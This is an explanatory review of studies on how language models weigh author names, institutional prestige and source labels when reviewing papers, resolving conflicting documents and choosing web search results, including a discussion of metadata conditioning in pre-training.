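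Howell and colleagues measure the penalty for low-prestige universities relative to Harvard and Stanford. The first row of the table describes the reference author in their regression, a white man at one of those two universities. Adding the second row gives the result for a white man at a low-prestige university, whose paper still scored 0.3% higher with the editor and 0.5% higher with the reviewer than a paper with no author. GPT-4o-mini apparently raised scores slightly for any named author and further for one at a prestigious university. Testing papers with a meaningless author line would show whether the first increase depends on naming a person.

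Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average. One combination, gender and university prestige, still had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Women did worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the prestigious ones, by 0.6% of the reviewer's score and 1.6 points in rejections.

To look for a cause, Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. The model gave authors at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women, compared with real rates of 53.7% and 40.8%. This shows that an OpenAI model associates prestige with success, but not that the association lowered the review scores. The CVs also contained large gender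 gaps, which hardly appeared in the reviews.

### Stated ratings and token probabilities

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Each version of a paper named one invented author, at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. The researchers compared every version with a highly ranked university to every version with a lower-ranked one.

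They recorded two ratings. The stated rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes. The expected rating is the average of all ten numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Suppose a model gives probability only to 6 and 7. If the probability of 7 is 41% when the paper lists one university and 43% when it lists another, the expected ratings are 6.41 and 6.43, but the model writes 6 both times.

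The table covers the accepted papers. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of comparisons in which the higher-ranked university got the better rating, then the percentage in which the lower-ranked one did. The rest were ties. The share columns, calculated from those figures, leave out the ties:

| Model | Stated rating | Higher-ranked share | Expected rating | Higher-ranked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
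| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 74% | 68.6 / 26.6 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 61% | 56.8 / 27.7 | 67% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 72% | 65.3 / 29.8 | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 70% | 49.8 / 29.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | 77% | not reported | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | 71% | not reported | – |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities. With Ministral, the higher-ranked university won 4.3% of comparisons on the stated rating and 68.6% on the expected rating. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite this gap to suggest that post-training masks a preference the model still has.

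Rounding is a simpler explanation. Expected ratings have two decimal places, so they rarely tie, and a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Without ties, the higher-ranked university's share of wins is about the same for both kinds of rating, and slightly lower for expected ratings in five of the seven models that have them. The expected ratings therefore reveal the same preference in many more cases, but they don't show that the hidden preference is stronger. Comparing a model before and after post-training would test the researchers' explanation.

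A small preference can still change the recommendation for a borderline paper. QwQ 32B recommended accepting 21.4% of the rejected papers when the author was at a higher-ranked university and 17.5% when the author was at a lower-ranked one. It recommended rejecting 3.2% of the accepted papers with the higher-ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one. Each set had 126 papers, so these gaps are about five and six papers.

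An author's record affected ratings more than their university did in some models. An author with 100 publications at top venues got a higher stated rating than one with none in 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Senior researchers also got higher ratings than undergraduates, in 6% to 15% of comparisons for some small models and in more than 25% for several others. Gender effects were smaller and differed in direction. Mistral Small, for example, tended to favour women.

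Some of the written reviews mentioned the author's university. One called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign", and one by Gemini treated the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources. Others gave an author from a little-known university the benefit of the doubt.

### Famous names and invented careers

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested two different cues, a person's fame and a university's name, on 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. Each paper had 27 versions. Ten carried the name of a leading economist, ten a randomly generated name and six the name of a university, and one was blind. Four models each rated every version once, on a six-point scale from "definite reject" to "accept as is".

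Random names made no significant difference compared with the blind version. Famous names raised GPT-4o mini's, Gemma 3 27B's and Llama 3.3 70B's ratings, but not Claude 3.5 Haiku's. A leading male economist's name added 0.39 points to GPT-4o mini's ratings, more than the gap between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th.

The three models that favoured famous names rated papers lower under the names of leading women than under those of leading men, but they did not penalise random female names. Fame could explain this if the five men on the list were better known than the five women. Matching the men and women on citations or prizes would separate the effects of fame and gender.

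All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than the blind versions. Gemma also rated papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa lower than the blind versions.

A famous economist's reputation is already in a model's training data. To test the effect of reputations that aren't, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, used a model to invent an impressive and an unimpressive CV for the first author of each of 500 abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral and two Llama 3 models scored the abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, with and without the CVs. In a separate test with 1,000 abstracts, Sajeva and Merialdo added famous researchers' names.

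Unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. Sajeva and Merialdo conclude that low credibility affects models' scores more reliably than high credibility does. However, many abstracts already had the maximum score on several criteria, so those scores could not rise.

The researchers tried to solve this by looking for increases only in the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and decreases only in the highest-scoring tenth. But any added text that disturbs the scores at random will tend to raise the lowest ones and lower the highest ones. Comparing the effect of a CV with that of an irrelevant passage of the same length would show how much of the change came from the author's career.

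High status doesn't help in every academic task. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, especially if that person came from a low-income country, while two small open models preferred the person from the Global North. The larger models seem to have treated coming from a poorer country as a sign of need.

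The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviewed no papers. In the filename experiment, names still slightly shifted the marks that 2026 models gave, but the texts weren't scientific papers.

### Human reviewers

People react to authors' names too, sometimes very strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarise an experiment that Huber and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022. A Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher had written a finance paper together. Huber and colleagues sent it to 3,300 potential reviewers, varying which author's name was visible:

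| Name shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 22.6% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Early-career researcher | 65.4% |

The 42.8-point gap is far larger than the half-point effect of prestige on GPT-4o-mini's rejections. Part of the difference comes from the papers. Huber's was an unpublished manuscript that about half of the blind reviewers wanted to reject, while Howell and colleagues used published articles that the model seldom rejected. Comparing odds partly adjusts for these different rejection rates, but the effects still differ. The early-career researcher's name multiplied the odds of rejection by about 6.5 compared with the laureate's, and a low-prestige university multiplied them by about 1.08.

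A Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger cue than an invented name with a Harvard affiliation. None of the researchers gave people and models the same manuscripts under the same names, so these studies can't show whether a model would increase or reduce the bias in human review.

Planting deliberate errors in manuscripts, as an older experiment did, would improve the tests of models. Kanu Okike and colleagues sent 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal a mock manuscript with five such errors, as The Scientist reported in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. Half of the reviewers believed that two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons had written it. Counting the errors each group finds would show whether a famous name makes reviewers less careful, which a quality score can't show.

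### Reputation as evidence of quality

One possible defense of these models is that reputation predicts quality, since good laboratories attract good researchers and can afford better equipment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Laband and Piette, which found that journals accepted more papers from authors connected with their editors, but also that those papers later attracted more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, because the people who cite a paper can see its authors' names.

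Howell and colleagues answer that the university could add no information about the work, because every version of a manuscript had the same content. That is true of their experiment, where they assigned universities at random, but the model had no information about the random assignment. Among real submissions, a well-known laboratory's name is still weak evidence if the laboratory is less likely to make mistakes that the text doesn't reveal. So although the experiment shows that the model uses prestige, it can't show that prestige is worthless as evidence.

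Double-blind review can be justified even if prestige is some evidence of a paper's quality, because the case for it rests partly on a view of what a review is for. Howell and colleagues define impartiality as applying the same criteria in the same way to every submission. A university's average record is not a feature of the paper, and an author can't change it by improving the argument or collecting more data.

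When reviewers use an author's reputation to judge a paper, they also make reputation weaker evidence of quality. Publications build reputations, so the author's reputation then partly reflects the help it gave to earlier papers. A hiring committee that sees both a candidate's university and their publications would count the university twice, because it also helped the papers get published. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage the Matthew effect. A journal can therefore have good reason to hide names from reviewers even if it accepts that they carry some information.

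### Removing the names

Howell and colleagues, like Pataranutaporn and colleagues, recommend that editors remove authors' names and institutions before a model reads a paper. Howell and colleagues expect this to work better than telling the model to be fair, because earlier studies found that such instructions led to superficial or unstable improvements. Models can still judge quality to some extent without names and institutions. In the economics study, all four models gave higher average ratings to anonymous papers from higher-ranked journals.

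Names are harder to hide from human reviewers than from a model. Software can delete the author line from every manuscript, and an editor can check exactly what text the model received. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy note in *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* that many organisations don't anonymise submissions, partly because enforcing it can be too expensive. They studied a compromise at IOP Publishing, which strongly encouraged authors to remove their names but didn't require it.

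A paper's text can still reveal who wrote it after the names are removed. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training, with five experts in the field as possible authors. The models narrowed down the candidates more efficiently than people did, even without clues from writing style or references. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to each researcher's characteristic topics and ways of framing a problem.

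Choosing an author from five candidates is much easier than naming one unaided, and a model that can identify an author when asked may not do so while reviewing. Researchers could test whether such guesses affect reviews by checking whether a model rates anonymized papers of equal quality higher when its best guess at the author is a famous person.

Score differences between groups can also remain after names are removed. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, had ChatGPT score 89,744 articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment without giving it author information. Articles with male first authors scored slightly higher in most subjects, and the gap was often larger than in the official scores. ChatGPT might have inferred the author's gender, but it might also have given higher scores to topics or methods more common in men's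 papers.

### Papers a model remembers

Removing the names is even less effective if the model's training data included a version of the paper. Before altering the ten PNAS articles, Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini who had written them. Without internet access, it correctly identified who wrote six. The published versions had appeared after its training data ended, but the data included earlier drafts and press coverage. The researchers rewrote the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

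Pataranutaporn and colleagues used recent economics papers to avoid this problem, but they note that most economics papers circulate as preprints before publication. The models may therefore have recognised some papers even in the versions without author names. If a model recognised a paper, a false name would have conflicted with what it had learned about who wrote it, which could have reduced the measured effect.

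In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) tested whether models rely on the text in the prompt or on what they learned in training. The models had to judge whether a cancer trial had met its main goal. For each of 250 published trials, Windisch made a second abstract with the result reversed. Some prompts also included the original paper's DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication.

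| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed abstract with original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The figures show accuracy. In the last two rows, the reversed result counts as correct. The models nearly always followed the abstract, even when it contradicted the published result. Adding the DOI lowered accuracy by one percentage point for Gemini and Claude (two or three trials out of 250), which could easily be chance.

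Given only the DOI, the models scored slightly above 58.4%, which they would have got by always answering that the trial had succeeded. They could have done this without remembering the papers, because a DOI often identifies the journal, and some journals publish more successful trials than others. Titles also sometimes reveal the result.

These results are reassuring for questions that the text answers directly. An abstract usually states whether a trial met its goal, but no sentence in a manuscript settles whether the work is original or important. When judging originality or importance, a model that recognises a paper could be influenced by who wrote it or how others received it, and Windisch's experiment doesn't test this.

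A manuscript that has never been public can't be in the model's training data, so removing the names hides most of the information the model could have about the authors. For a paper that has circulated as a preprint, an editor could first ask the model to name the authors, as Howell and colleagues did. A correct answer would show that the review isn't blind, but a wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it is, because a model may have learned how people received a paper without being able to name its authors.

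## Source names when agents choose or documents disagree

A search assistant that hides every source discards useful evidence, whereas an editor loses little by taking the names off a manuscript. For example, a national statistics office is more likely than an anonymous account to have a country's population right. It is hard to tell whether a model gives a source's name the right weight.

Bayes' rule supplies the right weight if the reader knows how often each source is correct. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 70%, their errors are independent, and a question has only two possible answers. When they disagree, the first source is right with probability

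(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%.

Real sources rarely come with such figures, so an experimenter usually can't say that a model should have moved by 10 points instead of 20. A mistake is easier to identify when the model gives weight to something that adds no evidence, such as a copy of a claim it has already read.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on fictional people, buildings, companies and events, so that no model could already know the facts. They made 7,440 pairs of tables. The two tables in a pair described the same thing but gave different, equally plausible values for one detail, such as a person's nationality. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers with names like "The (town) Herald", people with ordinary names, and social media accounts with handles such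 as "@GrantedMortal7505".

The model had to choose between the two values, and the researchers measured how much the probability it gave each one changed when sources appeared above the tables. If a model gives value A 60% without sources, and 75% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the result without sources removes any preference the model already had for the value itself. The researchers also used identical table layouts to remove differences in style, and showed every pair in both orders.

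All 13 models favoured a value with any source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, with little difference between people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government sources and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The order hardly changed when the models could also answer "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose that option, although the prompt didn't establish which value was correct.

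All the models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. A source's academic title, age and gender had only weak effects.

This order is a sensible default, but the experiment can't show whether the models trust governments too much, because its facts were invented and no answer was correct. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking suits every context. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, so an individual can outrank an institution.

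### Repeating the weaker source

A clearer mistake appeared when Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim. They set one government table against a social media claim that appeared in three different ways:

| Social media side | Average change in preference (points) | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
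| One table naming both users | 6.2 | Government |

In the earlier example, the 90% source has a 79% chance of being right against one 70% source. That chance stays at 79% if the weaker source repeats itself, but falls to 62% if a second, independent 70% source agrees with it. A careful reader should respond to the number of independent supporters and ignore copies. The models did nearly the opposite, shifting by 30 points for a copy from the same user and by only 6 for a second supporter named in the same table.

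Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better, though the researchers tried it on only one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The sources were newspapers and people in training, and government agencies and social media users in the test.

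Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a table from a government source conflicted with one that had no source. The preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Removing duplicate tables before giving the rest to the model would have solved the problem in this experiment. Removing duplicates is harder on the web, because the same claim appears in different words and a program can't easily tell a copy from independent confirmation.

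### Sources that a model should ignore

A model can choose the better of two sources just by ranking them, but if it finds only one source, and a bad one, it has to judge whether to use it at all. Google's AI Overviews apparently failed to do this in 2024, when they advised people to put glue on pizza based on a joking Reddit post.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested both abilities. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each document carried a matching web address. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first task, the only document with the answer came from an unreliable source, so the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third,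 the model had to write a factual summary from two such documents.

The table gives the error rates, in percent, when the unreliable source was the anonymous forum 4chan and the reliable one, where there was one, was Britannica:

| Model | Answered from 4chan alone | Wrong or no answer when the two conflicted | Used 4chan's claim in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
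| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always picked Britannica's figure over 4chan's, but it also almost always repeated 4chan's figure when that was the only one available. It could evidently rank the two sources, but it had no threshold below which it would refuse to use one, even when explicitly instructed to do so.

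A model may recognise a bad source and still use it. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a fan fiction story was not a factual source, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

The documents imitated the style of their supposed sources, so the models may have responded more to the style than to the address. A second test used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a small contradictory detail added to each, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Error rates were higher, at 28.8% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a refusal to answer counted as an error, and Gemini refused in 22% of cases, so most of its errors were due to excessive caution and it seldom adopted the unreliable site's version.

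A label that names no specific source can also affect a model's answer. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions with a claim about the answer that came from either "a document" or the user. The document's claim had more influence than the user's in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Most models accepted outside claims without much regard for whether they were correct. When models had first answered wrongly, they adopted a correct claim in 78% to 90% of cases on average, but when they had first answered correctly, they kept their answer despite a wrong claim in only 31% to 41%. Fine-tuning on examples with helpful and misleading claims made models better at distinguishing between the two.

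### News outlets, journals and shops

Real source names have reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, paper abstracts or product descriptions that had the same meaning but different source names. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another, while the smallest models' preferences were weak. None of the 12 was a leading model even at its release, and the strongest commercial one was GPT-4.1 mini.

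The preferences depended on the subject. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* version 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. The models seem to use a rough knowledge of what each source is good at, as a careful reader would, since a fixed preference for famous names would not produce this pattern.

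The questions also gave the models a reason to use that knowledge. The news prompt asked which story had the higher journalistic standards, and an outlet's record is relevant to that even when two stories have the same content. These results are therefore weak evidence of bias, though they show that models have learned sources' reputations and use them.

Khan and colleagues looked for irrational preferences by replacing the names with credentials. One credential was the h5-index, the largest number h such that a journal or conference published h papers in the last five years with at least h citations each. All the models favoured a higher index. Follower counts gave less consistent results. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 mini favoured news sources with fewer followers, but when choosing between stories, it favoured stories from sources with more. Models also treated "K years old" differently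 from "established in year Y", though both give the same information.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor substitute for a label swap. Schuster and colleagues also found that direct questions exaggerated the preference shown in the model's behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and reversed it in 38.

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects articles on each event from the political left, centre and right. For each event, the model chose one of three articles, with their sources hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the sources moved most of the larger models towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models chose them much more often. Counting only the chosen articles would therefore have made trust in certain outlets look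 like agreement with their politics.

Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew, and sometimes increased it. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling the model what to prioritise worked better. GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt asked it to put price first.

In the AllSides test, the source names determined many of the choices, which matters to a reader who wants a range of views. We can't tell from the test how much trust in the outlets would have been justified, because the outlets may differ in accuracy and the researchers didn't measure how accurate the articles were.

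### Agents that do their own searching

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending a search query and choosing from the results. *Source Preference in the Wild* tested 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents searched the live web and could select any number of suitable results.

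Real search results differ in quality, so a model might choose one site more often because its offers are better. To control for this, the researchers had a separate language model check each result's title and snippet, with the site's name removed, against the requirements in the request, such as "machine washable" or "under $50". They then compared results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

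Each site still faced a different mix of rivals, as sports teams do in a league where they don't all play each other. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a rating β for every site from all the comparisons at once. A comparison counts as a tie if the agent selects both results or neither, and ν sets how common ties are. With the average site at β = 0, a site's preference score is

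τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2)).

If ν is 2, two average sites tie half the time. A site with β = 0.8 then has a score of about 0.20, so the agent should select its results about 20 percentage points more often than an average site's.

The agents agreed closely on which sites to favour. These are the lowest and highest scores among the 12 agents, in percentage points:

| Site | Type of search | Range of scores |
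|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Papers | +16 to +34 |
| Walmart | Products | +11 to +25 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 to +21 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 to +27 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 to −3 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 to −5 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 to −19 |

### When the worse result wins

A preference between equally good results may not harm the user, but it matters more when a favoured site has the worse result. The researchers therefore paired results that met the same requirements, except for one that only the better result met. They then measured how often the agent chose the worse result when it selected exactly one of the two.

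Across all agents and types of search, the median was 68% when the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site. It was 2% when the sites were swapped and 19% when both sites were neutral. Errors in judging the requirements may account for part of the 19%, since the checking model agreed with human annotators on only 85% to 89% of requirements.

The headline figure combines attraction to one site with avoidance of the other. The published rates for each agent allow a separation. The table gives the median over the agents, in percent:

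| Site with the worse result | Site with the better result | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 19.5 | 19 | 18 |
| Preferred | Neutral | 35 | 40.5 | 34 |
| Neutral | Dispreferred | 71 | 50 | 41.5 |
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 82.5 | 65 | 64.5 |

In product searches, the effect came mostly from agents avoiding certain sites, and the sites themselves help explain why. Among the 20 most common sites, those avoided include YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. A video about a shirt can mention every feature the user asked for, but the user can't buy the shirt from it. Similarly, a Medium post may cover the right topic when the user asked for a paper. The checking model checked only the stated requirements, so some of these "worse" choices were probably right.

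This objection doesn't explain all the results. Booking.com and Expedia offer the same service, yet ten of the 12 agents significantly preferred Booking.com, and half significantly avoided Expedia. The rates for preferred against neutral sites are also well above those for two neutral sites. So a preference for well-known sites does seem to make users miss some better results, but less often than the two-thirds figure suggests.

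### Hiding and exchanging the sites

Results from different sites also differ in ways that a list of requirements doesn't capture, such as how detailed the snippets are. To isolate the effect of the names, the researchers replayed the same search results to 11 of the agents, first with all site names and addresses hidden and then with them restored. Restoring the names and addresses raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of disfavored sites by an average of 5.9. In nine of the 11 agents, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

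They then swapped the addresses on pairs of equally good results, one from a preferred and one from a dispreferred site, and made the agent choose between them. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the agent chose the preferred address than the other. For example, a difference of 19.2 means that the agent chose the preferred address 59.6% of the time.

| Agent | Products | Hotels | Papers |
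|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 (not significant) | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

The differences were positive for all 12 agents in all three types of search. Most were larger than the shifts of under 10 points that Chiang and Lee found when they swapped the web addresses of two conflicting pages.

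However, an address also shows what kind of page it is, so an agent that rejects a shirt labelled "facebook.com" may only be looking for a shop. Another part of the study avoided this problem by comparing shops with each other. Llama 3.1 8B chose between equally good products labelled as coming from Amazon or from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. It picked Amazon 54% to 57% of the time, a difference of 7 to 14 points, compared with 43.7 points for the same model in the product swaps above. The two tests used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that much of the effect in product searches comes from the kind of site rather than the brand.

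### A shortcut learned in training

In the search results, sites whose offers met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores. Among the 20 most common sites for each agent, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. The agents' preferences for certain sites therefore have some basis, but the agents also apply them when the results are equally good.

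*Source Preference in the Wild* shows how training can produce this. The researchers invented sites with names such as Kelto and Varnis and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. They used direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model's preferred answers more probable relative to its rejected ones. In one version of the training data, the better product came from Kelto in 80% of pairs. Afterwards, the models chose between products that met the same requirements:

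| Share of training pairs in which the target site had the better product | Choices of the target site between equally good products |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.4% to 51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% |

Whether a product was better depended only on its title and description. The model could read both, so the site's name added no information. The models learned the overall association between site and quality without learning that it disappears once the content is known.

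The same method can remove a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. The experiment establishes a possible cause of such preferences, but it doesn't show that commercial models acquired theirs this way.

### Filling in a missing price

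The second proposed cause is missing information. One agent had to find a T-shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. It chose the Walmart result over the eBay one on the grounds that Walmart's prices are typically low.

This is a reasonable use of a source name. The price is unknown, so the shop's usual prices are evidence about it, although the agent may overestimate how strong that evidence is. Once both results state the same price, the inference should have no further effect. The researchers tested this by adding an identical, acceptable price to both products. They also tried two instructions. One said that the web address had no relation to the price, and the other said that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap. The table gives the share of choices that went to the preferred shop, in percent:

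| Model | No change | Same price added | "No relation" | "Usually cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |

Adding the price made a large difference to the two 8B models, but Qwen3.5 still chose the preferred shop almost 94% of the time. A missing price therefore explains little of the preference in the other three models. Other missing details may explain more, and so may differences between the products, since they appear to have kept their original sites in this test.

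Telling the model to disregard the address failed, just as telling it to be unbiased had failed with news articles. Telling it that the other shop was cheap worked, but only by replacing one assumption with another that might be false. A developer would also need to know in advance which shops the model avoids. It is safer to give the model the facts when they are available.

### Labels that anyone can write

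A source name is evidence only if it is genuine. Suppose passages from a publisher are right 95% of the time. If one in five passages that carry its name is a forgery, and every forgery is false, a passage with that name is right only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. The odds have fallen from 19:1 to about 3:1. A model that still uses the 19:1 odds will give the forgeries as much weight as the real passages.

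The experiments suggest that models treat such labels as true. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the names of fictional government agencies were enough to change the models' answers, as were invented circulation figures and follower counts. In *The SMeL Test*, GPT-4o had written the "Britannica" articles, and a model earned a good score by relying on them. That is the right behaviour only if the software around the model guarantees that the label is true.

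The models Khan and colleagues tested usually treated a source's name, web address and social media handle alike, but only when the forms looked similar. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its genuine handle, "@apfactcheck". Khan and colleagues warn of brand impersonation because, if models recognize a source by how much a handle looks like its name, a fake account with a more similar handle could receive more trust than the real one.

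Improving the model's judgement can't fully solve this, because a forged label can be identical to a genuine one, so the check has to happen outside the model. Software that fetches a page can record the page's address in a separate field and remove any source label that appears in the page's own text. It can also check the address against a list of known publishers, which would catch imitations that differ by a letter. However, a confirmed address shows only where the text appeared. On a site where anyone can post, it is weak evidence of who wrote the text or whether it is true.

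## Training on documents that carry source labels

The experiments so far don't show at which stage of training models learned to react to labels. They most likely learned it during pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web.

Developers usually strip the address, author and date from web pages before pre-training. Some researchers instead keep a label and put it in front of each document, which is the simplest form of metadata conditioning. Because they choose the labels, they can compare a model trained with them to one trained on the same documents without them.

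### Why a label helps a model predict text

Let m be the label and x₁, x₂, … the tokens of the document. Training adjusts the model to raise

Σ log P(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The sum usually covers only the document's tokens, so the model reads the label but gains nothing by predicting it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of web pages about Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, which range from biographies to jokes about his surname. Suppose that half of the pages that begin "Tim Cook is" come from an encyclopaedia and half from a joke forum, and that the next word is always "the" or "cooking":

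| Label | "the" | "cooking" |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 90% | 10% |
| Joke forum | 30% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 40% |

Without a label, the best a model can do is predict the 60/40 mixture every time, which gives an average log-probability of −0.67 (natural log). With the label, it can use the right row for each page, which raises the average to −0.47, so training favours a model that uses the label.

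The advantage shrinks as the document goes on, because the text itself reveals the source. If the next word is "cooking", the chance that the page comes from the forum is already 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 88%.

The training objective rewards a model for predicting what a source writes, whether or not it is true. If a forum keeps repeating a myth about Apple, the myth is the best prediction for text labeled with the forum's name. A model trained this way may therefore answer a question wrongly when the prompt is labeled with an unreliable site's name, even though it answers correctly without a label.

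### Domain names in front of web pages

Gao and colleagues at Princeton call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of its source, such as wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the documents have no label, so that the model also learns to work without one.

Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text with source labels. They then tested it, without labels, on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. It scored 56.7% on average, while an otherwise similar model trained without labels scored 55.7%. The model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with labels took a third less data to reach the same score.

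A one-point gain is modest. Gao and colleagues trained each model once and used 1,000 questions per benchmark, which leaves a sampling error of about half a point in each average. Scores rose on seven benchmarks and fell on three, and half of the average gain came from OpenBookQA. Better evidence comes from tests at three other model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with two other collections of web text, where the labels also helped.

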